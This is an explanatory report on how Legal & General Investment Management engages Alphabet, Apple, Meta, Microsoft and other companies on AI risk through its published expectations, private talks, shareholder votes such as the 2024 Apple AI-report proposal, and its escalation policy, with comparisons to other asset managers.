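# How Legal &amp; General Investment Management engages technology companies on AI risks

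## LGIM and the tools it has as a shareholder

Legal & General Investment Management (LGIM) is the asset management arm of Legal & General, a British insurance and pensions group founded in 1836. It invests money for pension schemes, other institutions and individual savers. Much of that money is in funds that track stock market indices, so LGIM owns a small part of most large listed companies, including the big technology companies. In 2023 it published its expectations for companies that make or use artificial intelligence (AI) and began to press Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft to meet them through meetings, letters and votes. Investors call this use of a shareholder's position "stewardship" and the direct contact with companies "engagement".

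LGIM managed £1.159 trillion at the end of 2023, according to *Active ownership* (2024), its annual account of its votes and engagements. The total has hardly changed since. L&G (2026) reported £1.2 trillion in its half-year results in August 2026. Legal & General combined LGIM with its alternative assets division in 2024 (The FS Forum, *L&G Asset Management appoints CMO*) and retired the LGIM brand in 2025. Companies House, the British company register, shows that the holding company was renamed L&G – Asset Management Limited on 7 March 2025.

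### Why an index investor votes instead of selling

An index fund manager promises clients the return of a fixed list of shares, and delivers it by holding everything on the list, usually in proportion to each company's size. A manager who dislikes how Microsoft handles AI cannot sell the fund's Microsoft shares without breaking that promise. The manager can still vote those shares and use the meetings that boards grant to people who control a lot of votes. LGIM likewise concludes that its index holdings make informed voting more important.

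Most of LGIM's clients hold their shares through pooled funds, and LGIM votes the same way with all the shares it has authority over. A small number of clients prefer to vote their own shares. A stewardship team, which had 26 people at the end of 2023, decides how LGIM votes. The team works alongside the portfolio managers but independently of them.

LGIM describes itself as a "universal owner", an investor with holdings across the whole economy. Such an investor loses money when one company in its portfolio harms the others. Suppose a software company sells a voice-cloning tool that makes bank fraud easy. A shareholder who owns only the software company profits, but one who also owns the banks loses money to the fraud, and so has a financial reason to want safeguards even if they reduce the software company's sales. This reasoning covers only harm that affects the portfolio, so it may give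 LGIM little reason to act on injuries to people who own no shares and work for no listed company. LGIM also faces a free-rider problem, because it pays for its engagement while every other shareholder benefits.

At the start of 2023, after reviewing the themes it had used for five years, LGIM settled on six themes for engaging with companies: climate, nature, people, health, governance and digitisation. AI comes under digitisation, where LGIM's stated aim is to set minimum standards for how companies manage the risks. Within a theme, LGIM picks companies by how far they fall short, how much its clients have invested in them, and their "engage-ability", the likelihood that its influence will change anything. An engagement typically lasts 18 to 36 months.

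### The escalation steps

When talking does not work, LGIM moves to stronger tools, which it calls escalation. LGIM sets out the steps in this order:

1. It publishes its minimum expectations, so that a company knows the standard before anyone votes on it.
2. It applies vote sanctions, which are votes against a director or another board resolution because the company falls short of a published expectation.
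3. It engages jointly with other investors. LGIM's own block of votes is small. In a close contest over the board of the Italian bank Mediobanca in October 2023, LGIM called back every share it had lent out in order to vote them all, and by its estimate its holding still came to just under 1% of the vote.
4. It pre-declares, meaning that it announces how it will vote before the meeting takes place. LGIM has done this on its blog since 2021, and other shareholders can read the reasons while they are still deciding.
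5. It files a shareholder proposal, a request that goes to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Shareholders voted on three proposals that LGIM had co-filed in the 2023 season.
6. As a last resort, it divests.

LGIM does not follow this order strictly. Elsewhere in the same report it lists shareholder proposals last, and it often uses several methods at once. Its dealings with Nestlé show the progression fairly well. For some years LGIM and other investors asked the company to set a target for selling healthier food. Nestlé announced one in September 2023, but the target counted baby food and vitamin supplements, so Nestlé could have met it without selling any more healthy food. LGIM then co-filed a proposal for the 2024 meeting.

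LGIM calls divestment "a blunt and often ineffective tool", because an investor who sells may lose sight of the problem. It does exclude some companies from most of its Future World funds and certain other strategies, for instance over thermal coal or a failure to meet its minimum climate standards. It limits the climate exclusions so that a fund doesn't stray too far from its index. Where the remaining funds cannot divest, LGIM votes against the chair or other directors instead, under its *North America Corporate Governance and Responsible Investment Policy* (2024).

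An investor who will not sell has little to threaten a company with, and executives know it, but companies sometimes need their shareholders' votes. LGIM defends keeping its shares by arguing that selling is weak, because the shares pass to someone who may care less and the company loses no cash. That is right, but it does not show that keeping the shares gives LGIM any influence. The vote at the insurer Aegon is better evidence. In September 2023 Aegon wanted shareholders to approve moving its legal home to Bermuda, on terms that would end their votes on share buybacks and final dividends. LGIM met the chief executive twice that month to object. Aegon announced better terms on 15 September, the day after an engagement with LGIM, and 98.7% of the votes then went in favour. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on voting, had also opposed the original terms, so LGIM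 cannot claim all of the credit. Such leverage is much harder to find at a technology company, which does not need its shareholders' approval to release an AI model.

### A vote against a director: Pearson

Pearson, the British education company, is an example of what LGIM can do at an ordinary annual meeting. In late 2022, Pearson consulted LGIM on a new pay policy meant to bring the pay of its US-based chief executive closer to American levels. The policy would raise his maximum bonus from 200% to 300% of salary and his long-term share award from 350% to 450%. On a salary of $1.25 million, he could receive up to $2.5 million more a year.

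LGIM supported some of this but opposed the pension, which was 16% of salary, or about $200,000 a year. The pension followed British practice and was more than an American executive could expect. LGIM complained that Pearson had followed the more generous country's practice for each part of the package.

Pearson kept the pension in, and at the meeting in April 2023 LGIM voted against the policy. LGIM also voted against re-electing the director who chaired the pay committee, because it had opposed pay at Pearson for more than one year. The second vote, which LGIM announced in advance, extended its objection from the policy to a named director.

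The policy passed with 46.4% of votes against it, since it needed only half in favour. The result doesn't show how many other shareholders followed LGIM's announcement and how many had reached the same view on their own. Pearson contacted shareholders afterwards, as the UK's governance code expects after heavy dissent, and LGIM repeated its view, but it reports no change to the pension. Even though shareholders have a direct say on this subject and the opposition nearly won, the vote led only to embarrassment and further discussion.

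### Dual-class shares

At some technology companies, outside investors cannot outvote the founders. These companies have dual-class shares, where one class, usually the founders', carries more votes per share than the other. For example, in a company with 1,000 shares, the founder might hold 150 with ten votes each, while outside investors hold the other 850 with one vote each. The founder then owns 15% of the company but casts 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, or 64%. Even if every outside investor votes against the founder, they lose with 36% of the vote.

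Meta's Class B shares, most of them held by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, carry ten votes each. The pensions magazine IPE reported that a proposal to give every share one vote failed with about 26–27% support. In May 2024, almost 60% of the shareholders who were not insiders backed a proposal to let Meta's lead independent director put items on the board's agenda over Zuckerberg's objection. The Canadian investor group SHARE pointed out that this proposal failed because Zuckerberg opposed it.

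LGIM believes each share should carry one vote. In 2022 it wrote to more than 160 US companies that appeared to have dual-class shares. *Equal voting rights* (2022), LGIM's guide for company boards, gave them two ways to comply. They could plan an end to the structure or let shareholders vote regularly on keeping it. From 2023 LGIM would oppose the board chair, or another senior director, at US companies that did neither, and it did so at 265 companies that year. It made some exceptions, such as supporting Mastercard's chair after the company explained that its second class of shares had no votes and made up less than 1% of the total.

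LGIM's report does not name the 265, so it is unclear whether they included Meta and Alphabet. Both have founder shares with extra votes and no end date, so the policy appears to have called for a vote against a senior director at each. The rule probably made little difference at Meta, because Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive and LGIM already opposed anyone who held both posts. The official results in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) show about 16% of votes against the chair, John Hennessy, compared with 1.4% against the co-founder Larry Page. Many outside shareholders evidently singled out the chair, but the results do not identify them or their reasons.

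### The scale of the work

LGIM voted on 148,794 resolutions at more than 15,580 meetings in 2023. Its stewardship team also held 364 meetings or calls with companies and counted 2,136 written engagements. These figures need some care because more than four in five of the engagements were in writing, in a year when LGIM ran its largest letter-writing campaign so far, on climate. The 364 meetings and calls averaged 14 per team member. Jeannette Andrews, a director in the stewardship team, has since argued in a sponsored interview with Civil Society (*Jeannette Andrews*, 2026) that investors should report what changed instead of how many engagements they held or votes they cast.

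The voting total comes to more than 5,700 resolutions for each of 26 people, too many to consider one by one, so LGIM relies on its published rules. It writes these policies into standing voting instructions, which it sends through ISS's electronic platform, and overrides them where a company gives it good reason. Expectations backed by a standing instruction are applied to every company that fails to meet them, while others are applied only if somebody decides to act.

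### No automatic vote on AI

LGIM has such a rule for climate. It tests more than 5,000 companies against minimum standards, and in 2023 it identified 342 of them for vote sanctions (LGIM, 2024). That was also the first year it applied sanctions over deforestation, and about 100 more companies faced them for lacking an adequate policy or programme. LGIM also voted against 75 large British and American companies over the lack of women in senior management.

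For AI, the same announcement lists expectations but mentions no sanction. A sanction would have been hard to apply because, according to LGIM, companies disclosed little about AI and data providers were still working out what to measure, so LGIM could not easily judge which companies met the standard. A rule on deforestation can start from whether a company has a policy, but it is much harder for an outsider to assess whether a board understands its company's AI systems.

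L&G most likely still had no voting sanction on AI in February 2026, more than two years after it published its expectations. By contrast, it had moved from letters to votes on dual-class shares in about a year. The contents list of LGIM's *Global corporate governance and responsible investment policy* (2024) has a heading for cybersecurity but none for AI. The evidence for later years is less direct. L&G's *Governance*, a web page on its work in 2024, repeats the AI expectations and describes the talks with the four technology companies, but mentions no sanction. In February 2026 the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action compared investors' approaches in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). It placed L&G among those with standalone expectations on AI, separate from the investors who had written AI into their voting policies.

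The few investors that have gone further have kept wide discretion. Majority Action found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US asset managers. Railpen, which runs the pension scheme for Britain's railway workers, will "consider" opposing the responsible director, but only if a company misses its expectations and there is evidence of inadequate governance and "egregious social impact". San Francisco's public employees' pension fund may oppose a director once poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, and Vermont's pension commission reviews such cases individually. LGIM's approach to climate is stricter than any of these, because falling short is enough for a vote against. L&G can still vote against a director over AI, or support other shareholders' proposals on the subject, but it has to decide company by company.

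## What LGIM asks of companies on AI, and its talks with four of them

LGIM published its expectations of companies on AI in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. John Hoeppner, LGIM's head of US stewardship, set them out in the *CIO autumn update* (2023), a collection of articles for professional clients. He called his team optimists and expected AI to make companies more productive, but argued that investors would have to press for basic standards of governance, risk management and transparency to secure the gains.

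LGIM repeated a slightly shortened version of the list in Legal & General's April 2024 *Active ownership* report. LGIM said from the start that the expectations would change over time, but they have probably changed little, since Majority Action was still quoting the October 2023 wording as L&G's position in February 2026.

### Makers and users of AI

LGIM sorts companies into two tiers, those that make AI systems and those that use them. Both get the same list of requests, but LGIM examines the makers more closely because it expects them to have more AI-related liabilities. It also suggests that each company match its effort to its risks and business, so a supermarket that uses AI to forecast bread sales would need far fewer safeguards than Microsoft.

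There is a good case for starting with the makers, because a flaw in a widely sold model reaches every company that buys it. But liability is an imperfect guide to harm. An insurer that wrongly rejects thousands of claims using a model it bought is only a user, and would get less of LGIM's attention. According to Majority Action, the asset manager Federated Hermes instead concentrates on firms that build AI into business and consumer software, because it thinks they are especially well placed to shape how people use the technology. It also prefers small and medium-sized companies, whose managers are easier to reach.

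### What a company would have to show

The requests about the board are the easiest to check. LGIM asks each company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk and strategy. A line in a committee's charter would be enough, and any shareholder could look it up. That line shows only that somebody has the job, but investors with votes would know which director to oppose if things go wrong, as LGIM opposed the head of Pearson's pay committee.

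LGIM also wants the board to learn about the AI risks specific to the company's business at least once a year, and suggests that it consider using outside experts. A bank's board, for example, might attend a session on how the bank's lending model treats different groups of applicants. The bank could publish the session's date, subject and teacher, but outsiders would mostly have to take its word for these details and could not tell whether the directors had learned anything.

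Most of the requests come under risk management. LGIM asks for product safety assessments across the business cycle, including on human rights. These should cover both upstream issues, such as a company's data, and downstream ones, such as its clients. For example, a company that sells face recognition would have to ask whether the people in its training photos had agreed to that use, and what a police force might do with the product. It would have to publish the assessment or a fair summary to prove that it had asked. *Shaping the future of ethical AI*, a paper by the British asset manager Sarasin, reports that human rights impact assessments are rare and that the results of security testing are not always fully disclosed.

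LGIM also says companies exposed to high-risk systems "should consider" a third-party assessment. This would give shareholders the evidence that depends least on the company's own word, if the company named the assessor and published the findings. But a company can consider an assessment, decide against it and still meet the expectation. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is firmer. In the text Majority Action reproduces, it says AI systems "should be independently verified and regularly audited over time".

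LGIM also asks companies to identify their high-risk systems or inputs and to describe what they are doing, or plan to do, about the risk. It does not define "high-risk" in the list, so each company can decide for itself what to include, and shareholders have no way to see what it left out.

In the October 2023 version, LGIM also asked companies to seek the views of outside groups and civil society on these systems. A company's claim to have done so is one of the easier ones to verify, because a shareholder could ask the groups. The April 2024 list does not include this request, but LGIM presents that list as a summary, so it may not have meant to drop anything.

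LGIM's remaining request on risk is that companies offer reasonable ways to give feedback or seek a remedy when an AI system causes harm. For example, someone whose account an automated system closes by mistake should be able to reach a person who can reopen it. An outsider can test whether a complaints channel exists by using it, but to know whether it works, shareholders would need figures on how many complaints the company received and upheld, which LGIM does not ask for.

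On transparency, LGIM wants companies to disclose their governance policies and risk processes regularly. It is much harder to check whether staff follow these policies and processes than whether the documents exist. Sarasin says that companies often publish ethical principles without a clear plan for carrying them out. LGIM also wants companies to tell customers or civil society clearly when their services use AI. A label on a chatbot is easy to see, but a customer whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved, and so cannot complain that the bank didn't disclose it.

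### What LGIM means by "explainable"

LGIM asks companies to ensure that their AI systems are "explainable", meaning that the board and the relevant parts of the business can describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs. For example, a bank would plausibly satisfy LGIM if its directors could say that its lending model uses an applicant's income and repayment history to produce a score, that the bank trained the model on past loans, and that staff review every score near the cut-off.

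It would not tell an applicant why the model gave her 540 points instead of 600. To explain that, someone has to trace how the model combined the facts about her. This is possible with a simple formula but very hard with a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose. Responsible Investor's *Breaking the black box*, a comment article on AI governance, describes models that make decisions in ways their own developers cannot determine. When AI researchers talk about explaining a model, they often mean tracing how it reached a decision.

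Companies can pass LGIM's test today, and a board that fails it plainly does not understand what it is overseeing. The word "processes" is ambiguous, though. If it covers the computation inside the model, the makers of large language models would struggle to comply. LGIM addresses the request to directors and business staff, which suggests it wants the simpler description. Norges Bank asks for somewhat more, including how a company designed, trained and tested its systems and how they align with human values and intent.

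It is almost impossible to tell from a board's published documents whether it could give such a description. But an investor can ask a director in a private meeting to explain one of the company's AI systems, and judge the answer.

### Judging whether companies comply

LGIM admitted that companies at first disclosed too little for it to judge easily whether they were meeting its requests. It hoped that publishing the requests would prompt companies to act anyway, and it intended to help data providers obtain better information. LGIM also promised to escalate if companies fell short, which is hard to do until it can tell which ones have.

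Responsible Investor cites Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, which found that fewer than 20% of public companies gave details of how they reduced AI risks, and only 10% reported on assessments of fairness or bias. Disclosure was still lagging in August 2026, when the consultancy Sodali reviewed the voting guidelines, position papers and engagement practices of 65 large investment managers. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) concludes that investors' expectations are growing faster than boards' disclosure.

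### The talks with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft

LGIM describes its 2023 engagement on AI in a single line. It says it engaged with the four largest US technology firms that were building AI systems as products, and a footnote lists them as Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. LGIM does not explain why the list omits Amazon, which was worth more than Meta at the end of that year and also sold AI services. LGIM could not engage as a shareholder with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no listed shares.

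LGIM does not report what it asked each company, though it presumably raised the expectations it had just published. It also does not report how the companies responded or whether they changed anything. The only figures it gives for the four are its general scores for environmental, social and governance performance. Microsoft scored 73, up 5, while Alphabet was unchanged at 56. These scores cover far more than AI, so Microsoft's rise is not evidence of progress on AI. L&G reports that it "continued to engage" with the same four companies in 2024, again without giving a result.

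The people who took part are also unknown, although LGIM's usual practice gives some idea. It normally contacts the board chair first. The stewardship team's specialist for the sector attends most meetings, sometimes with portfolio managers, analysts or an expert on the subject. In 2023 LGIM dealt with companies mainly by call, video and email. Its contacts at companies range from chairs and chief executives to investor relations staff, according to *Taking action*, Legal & General's web page about its engagement. Which of these LGIM spoke to matters a good deal, because Alphabet's chair could take a concern to the rest of the board, while a member of the investor relations team can do little more than explain the existing policy and pass the message on.

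The one public sign of how the talks with Apple were going came early in 2024, when LGIM announced that it would vote for a shareholder proposal on AI at Apple's annual meeting. According to City AM's *Legal and General hits out at Apple’s plan*, LGIM complained that the company "discloses very little about its approach to managing AI-related risks". So Apple had not met the request for disclosure by then, whatever the two had discussed in 2023.

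Another British asset manager, abrdn, has described its talks with two of the same companies in slightly more detail. Its *Responsible AI* says that Apple had given no indication of when it would publish ethical guidelines, and that a key topic with Meta was due diligence, the work a company does to find and deal with risks.

LGIM has been much more specific elsewhere. Its *Quarterly engagement report* (2024), for the third quarter of that year, describes three meetings and several email exchanges with Hindalco, an Indian aluminium producer, about the company's climate plans. It lists what was still unclear afterwards, such as who was responsible for the plan and when the company would publish it, and explains that LGIM therefore voted against a director for the second year running. Readers can use these details to check later whether Hindalco has done what LGIM wanted. LGIM's account of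 the AI talks in 2023 includes no details that would allow a similar check.

Some of this silence is reasonable. Executives may talk more openly if they know LGIM won't publish the conversation. A few months of talks in 2023 could also hardly have produced much, because LGIM's engagements typically last 18 to 36 months. But by October 2026, 36 months had passed since LGIM published the expectations.

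If one of the four companies adopted something on LGIM's list, LGIM could not easily show that it was the cause, because other investors were asking for similar things. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders include the asset managers Amundi and Fidelity International, has engaged the largest technology companies since 2022. Majority Action reports that the coalition asks the companies to publish ethical principles for AI, put those principles into practice and assess the effects on human rights.

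AI was also a small part of L&G's engagement with companies. L&G counted 4,399 engagements in 2024, of which 3,174 dealt with climate change. AI was not among the four most frequent topics, and the fourth, company strategy, came up 201 times. If L&G counted AI as a separate topic, it therefore came up in fewer than 5% of the engagements.

### The human rights survey

In a 2024 campaign on human rights, LGIM wrote to the chairs of about 400 medium-sized and large companies in more than 40 countries. The companies were in six sectors that LGIM considers high-risk: utilities, energy, mining, clothing, cars and technology. Each letter set out LGIM's expectations for the sector and came with a questionnaire about the company's practices. LGIM planned to follow up with individual meetings, publish what it found and consider adding detail to its human rights policy.

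About 60 of the 400 companies (15%) replied, even though the questionnaire came from one of the world's largest asset managers. About ten of those that replied (16%) named AI as a key challenge. Ten companies, in a group that may include miners and clothing makers, cannot show how worried the technology industry is. The companies that replied may also have been the ones that already took human rights seriously. The finding does suggest that some boards now see AI as a human rights matter.

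### Risks the expectations leave out

Hoeppner began his 2023 article by saying that AI raises the prospect of "cataclysmic risks for humanity". None of the requests that follow deals with such risks directly. LGIM does not ask developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It does not ask what test result would stop them from releasing a model, how they protect their models from theft, or how staff would keep control of an advanced system that acts on its own. A company could choose to cover all of this under "high-risk AI systems", but LGIM does not specifically ask it to.

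LGIM also makes no specific request about some more ordinary risks that Hoeppner mentions, namely disruption to workers, intellectual property and trust in the information environment. Railpen's voting policy, as quoted by Majority Action, names job losses, misinformation and emissions from high power use. Royal London Asset Management (RLAM) also sets out expectations on the environmental effects of AI in *Sustainable and ethical AI*. L&G has addressed the energy use of data centres separately since 2025.

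LGIM could reply that its requests are about procedure, that a company with a competent board and honest risk assessments should find its own worst risks, and that a list of named dangers would soon be out of date. This approach is sensible for thousands of companies, most of which will never build a dangerous model. It is less convincing for AI makers, since LGIM put them in a separate tier and could have asked them harder questions. Norges Bank was more specific in a text that also covers both makers and users. It wants effective human oversight and control, evaluations of what could happen if a system fails, and safeguards against deception.

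Railpen leaves long-term risks out of its AI governance framework for a different reason. It considers them "virtually unknown", whereas it sees the short- and medium-term risks much more clearly. This is a fair reason not to write detailed rules about distant possibilities, but it does not apply to criminals misusing a model that is already on sale. Uncertainty is also not a good reason for a universal owner like LGIM to ask nothing, because a disaster that damaged the whole economy is the kind of loss it has most reason to prevent.

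## How LGIM has voted on AI at technology companies

LGIM's best-documented vote on AI took place at Apple's annual meeting on 28 February 2024. The AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds, an investment arm of the main US trade union federation, had proposed that Apple report on how it used AI. LGIM had already raised the subject with Apple privately, without success.

### The proposal and Apple's objections

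Under the proposal, Apple would report on how its operations used AI and publish whatever ethical guidelines it had for the technology. It could leave out confidential information. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor network, reproduces the full text in *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, part of its database of such proposals. The supporting statement warned of biased hiring, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and fake media in elections. It also mentioned the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent and payment. An investor could want the report without sharing all of the unions' aims.

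Apple first tried to keep the proposal off the ballot. US rules let a company leave out proposals about its ordinary business, and Apple's lawyers argued in October 2023 that management should choose which technologies to use. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), disagreed in a staff letter of 3 January, finding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and that it did not try to micromanage Apple. The SEC also turned down a similar request from Disney. Governance Intelligence (2024) described the two decisions as setting the tone for other technology companies.

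Apple (2024) explained the board's opposition in the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the meeting. The board argued that Apple's policies already dealt with discrimination, bias and privacy. It cited work with speakers of African American Vernacular English to improve the voice assistant Siri, and with volunteers of different ages and ethnicities to develop Face ID. It also considered the report far too broad, because almost every Apple product used AI, including the feature that detects when a user has fallen. The board said a full account could reveal plans to competitors, and that a report was premature while governments were still writing rules.

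The objection about breadth had some merit, because the proposal did not define AI or single out any use of it. But it hardly applied to the second request, since Apple could have listed its ethical guidelines for AI on one page or admitted that it had none. The policies the board cited were mostly about human rights, civil rights and privacy in general. The asset manager Candriam, which published its reasons in the PRI database, accepted that the policies broadly covered the social issues but objected that they did not deal specifically with harm from AI.

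### Why LGIM voted for the report

LGIM met Apple before the vote, but Apple did not commit to disclosing more. LGIM then announced on its blog that it would support the proposal, basing its explanation on the AI expectations it had published four months earlier (LGIM, 2024). It thought Apple had fallen behind its peers and might face more regulatory risk as a result. It also considered society's trust in AI a material risk.

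The comparison with peers was fair, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among seven companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Apple was not. Rathbones, another British investor that backed the proposal, cites those commitments in its case study *Apple* as part of the background to its own vote.

LGIM's announcement may have come too late to influence many other investors. *Abrdn challenges Apple on artificial intelligence* (McSherry, 2024) reported LGIM's and abrdn's plans on 26 February, two days before the meeting. Many large shareholders had probably already voted by then.

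### The result

The proposal received 37.5% of the vote. Apple's official count was 3.33 billion shares in favour, 5.55 billion against and 251 million abstaining. If the abstentions count as votes, support was 36.5%. A proposal on racial and gender pay gaps got 31% at the same meeting, and the other three shareholder proposals got less than 2% each.

LGIM, then Apple's tenth-largest shareholder, backed the proposal, as did the eighth-largest, Norges Bank Investment Management, according to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*. The three largest, Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway, held about a fifth of the shares between them. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar told ESG Investor that these three had probably not supported the proposal, and that close to a majority of the remaining shareholders could have done so.

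Stewart's estimate may be too low, because the holders of billions of Apple shares did not vote on the proposal. Apple's proxy statement lists the three investors as holding 3.22 billion shares in total. If they voted them all against, about 59% of the other votes were in favour. This figure is rough because the holdings date from December 2022 and the three may not have voted every share the same way.

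### What Apple published afterwards

Apple would not have had to act even if the proposal had passed. At the meeting, its chief executive, Tim Cook, promised to say more about generative AI later in the year, which Rathbones took as a good sign. But AppleInsider (2024) reported that Cook was effectively repeating what he had said before. He was also talking about Apple's plans for the technology rather than its handling of the risks.

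In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, and published four short principles for responsible AI, including designing with care and protecting privacy. The principles partly met the proposal's second request. Apple appears not to have published the broader report on AI in its own operations.

A new shareholder proposal at Apple's 2025 annual meeting was about how the company obtained data for AI. Apple responded that it did not train its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features, on users' private data or their interactions with its products. Morningstar's *What to Expect at Apple’s Annual Meeting* called the response sufficient and reported that the firm's voting advisers recommended voting against the proposal. It received 11.6% support, according to PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc*. The outside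 proposal that shareholders rejected in February 2026 was about Apple's operations in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investors Approve Executive Pay, Reject China Proposal* (2026).

There is no clear evidence that LGIM, the AFL-CIO or the vote as a whole caused any of these disclosures. In its quarterly report after the meeting, LGIM classed the vote as "significant" and gave the result, but reported no response from Apple. The principles appeared less than four months after the vote, but they accompanied a product launch that Cook had already promised. Apple also markets itself on privacy, so it had commercial reasons to publish such principles anyway, though the vote may have given it one more.

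### Votes at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet

LGIM's record at the other large technology companies is harder to establish. It publishes its votes online one day after each meeting, but of the large technology companies, only Apple and Amazon appear in its announced voting intentions for 2024. The table below lists the main AI proposals at the other four companies from December 2023 to December 2024 and marks missing information as "not found". This report also lacks L&G's votes on AI proposals at these four companies in 2025 and 2026.

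Several of the results come from the PRI database, including *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation* and *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, which covers Alphabet.

| Meeting | Request | LGIM's vote and reason | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Yearly report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Not found | 21.2% |
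| Amazon, May 2024 | Report on customer due diligence, meaning checks on how customers use its products | For: LGIM wanted more public information on human rights risks, and Amazon's reporting fell short of its AI expectations | Failed; figure not found |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | Not found | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Not found | About 17% |
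| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Not found | 17.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | Not found | 7.4% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | The 2023 request on misinformation, filed again | Not found | Not found |

LGIM's vote at Amazon is weaker evidence of its approach to AI than its vote at Apple. The proposal concerned products such as Ring doorbells and Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, and LGIM had already supported it in 2023, before publishing its AI expectations. In 2024 LGIM added AI to its reasons and said it would welcome more information on how Amazon educates people internally about AI and its risks.

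LGIM's statement does not mention the proposed AI committee at Amazon. LGIM may still have supported the proposal, because it said it would also support some proposals it had not listed. Its published expectations don't show whether it did, because a company could meet them by giving the proposed committee's work to an existing committee.

The missing votes are hard to guess, since LGIM does not support every proposal that fits its themes. At four Nordic banks in 2024, it agreed with the general aim of a climate proposal but voted against it because it found the wording too prescriptive. It also opposes what it calls "misleading" proposals, which it believes aim to undo progress on environmental and social matters. LGIM might have considered a proposal at Microsoft about AI bias against religious or political views to be one of these. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial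 Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* records only 0.69% support for that proposal.

### Votes against directors

Neither LGIM nor L&G is known to have opposed a director over the oversight of AI. The votes against directors that LGIM announced in 2024 were all about climate or pay. In January that year it also opposed a director of the American housebuilder DR Horton because the company had no women on its executive team.

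The closest case at a technology company is Broadcom, which designs AI chips. L&G voted against its director Henry Samueli in April 2025 over climate rather than AI, according to the Cereal Partners UK Pension Fund's *Implementation Statement* (2026), a yearly account of how the scheme's managers voted. L&G did not tell Broadcom about the vote beforehand.

L&G may still have voted over AI in one of the thousands of votes it does not publicise. The pension scheme's statement covers one L&G index fund, which voted on about 49,000 resolutions in 2025 and opposed management on 21% of them. L&G publishes its reason for each vote against management, so anyone could look up its votes against a particular company's directors. But a vote that nobody has noticed is unlikely to put much pressure on a board over AI.

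### How LGIM compares with other managers

Morningstar studied how 35 asset managers, 20 from the US and 15 from Europe, voted on 15 AI proposals in 2024 and early 2025. Average support was 30%, compared with 16% for about 400 environmental and social proposals in 2024 (IPE, 2025). Both figures are adjusted support, which excludes votes held by company insiders.

These averages need to be compared with care because 12 of the 15 AI proposals were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, where investors had obvious reasons to worry about AI. The larger group may also include many proposals like the three at Apple that got less than 2%. Support for AI proposals has also varied a good deal. Of the 18 that Majority Action counted in 2025, eight won more than 20% of the independent vote and five won more than 30%.

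On average, European managers supported the AI proposals in Morningstar's study more than 75% of the time, and American managers supported them 30% of the time. Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea backed every one they voted on. BlackRock backed one, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. Managers in favour often said that more disclosure would help them understand the risks, which was also LGIM's argument at Apple. Managers against tended to think that the company already disclosed or did enough, or that the proposal was too prescriptive.

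IPE's article does not say how LGIM voted, or whether it was among the 35. LGIM's votes at Apple and Amazon resemble those of the European managers, but two votes are too few to show that it is as consistent as Amundi or Candriam. The campaign group ShareAction, which organised the Nestlé proposal that LGIM co-filed, ranks asset managers by their votes on environmental and social proposals in general. Its ranking would not be enough to show how LGIM votes on AI.

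### Whether large minority votes move boards

Shareholders who file these proposals often know that they will lose, but hope that the board will respond to a large minority. In ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*, an organiser of the misinformation proposal at Meta acknowledged that the founder's extra votes make a win impossible without his support. Jessica Dheere of Open MIC, a US non-profit that co-filed the proposal, argued that shareholders had used the vote to tell Meta's management to deal with the issue. By Open MIC's count, the proposal won 53.6% of the votes not controlled by insiders, and a similar one at Alphabet won 45.7%. Stewart also sees such results as a signal to policymakers that companies need better safeguards.

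The proposals were only requests, and they failed. A Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick called the Apple proposal "decisively defeated", although it came closer to passing than the others at that meeting. Boards sometimes act on a proposal even after shareholders reject it, so what the companies did next is a better test of the votes' effect than whether the proposals passed.

LGIM has reported two such cases, both about climate. In 2022 LGIM and other investors, with about 20% of the votes in total, voted against the climate plan of APA, an Australian energy infrastructure company, which lacked a target for emissions from its suppliers and customers. In early 2024 APA confirmed to LGIM that it would set the target, and said that feedback from the investors who voted against the plan had strengthened its decision. This is good evidence that a minority can help, but APA had already said in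 2022 that it would finalise the target by 2025.

The oil and gas company Woodside is a counterexample. In 2022, 49% of votes went against its climate report, and in 2023 nearly 35% went against a director. The first vote was larger than the one at Apple, and the second threatened the director's seat, but LGIM still found no material changes in Woodside's next climate plan.

What a company does after a shareholder vote may have been planned before it. Microsoft promised the US government in July 2023 that it would publish a transparency report on responsible AI, according to its reply to the misinformation proposal, reproduced by GeekWire. The proposal later won the support of 21% of votes, and Microsoft published its first such report five months after the vote. Open MIC and its partners filed the proposal again in July 2024, so the report evidently did not give them everything they wanted.

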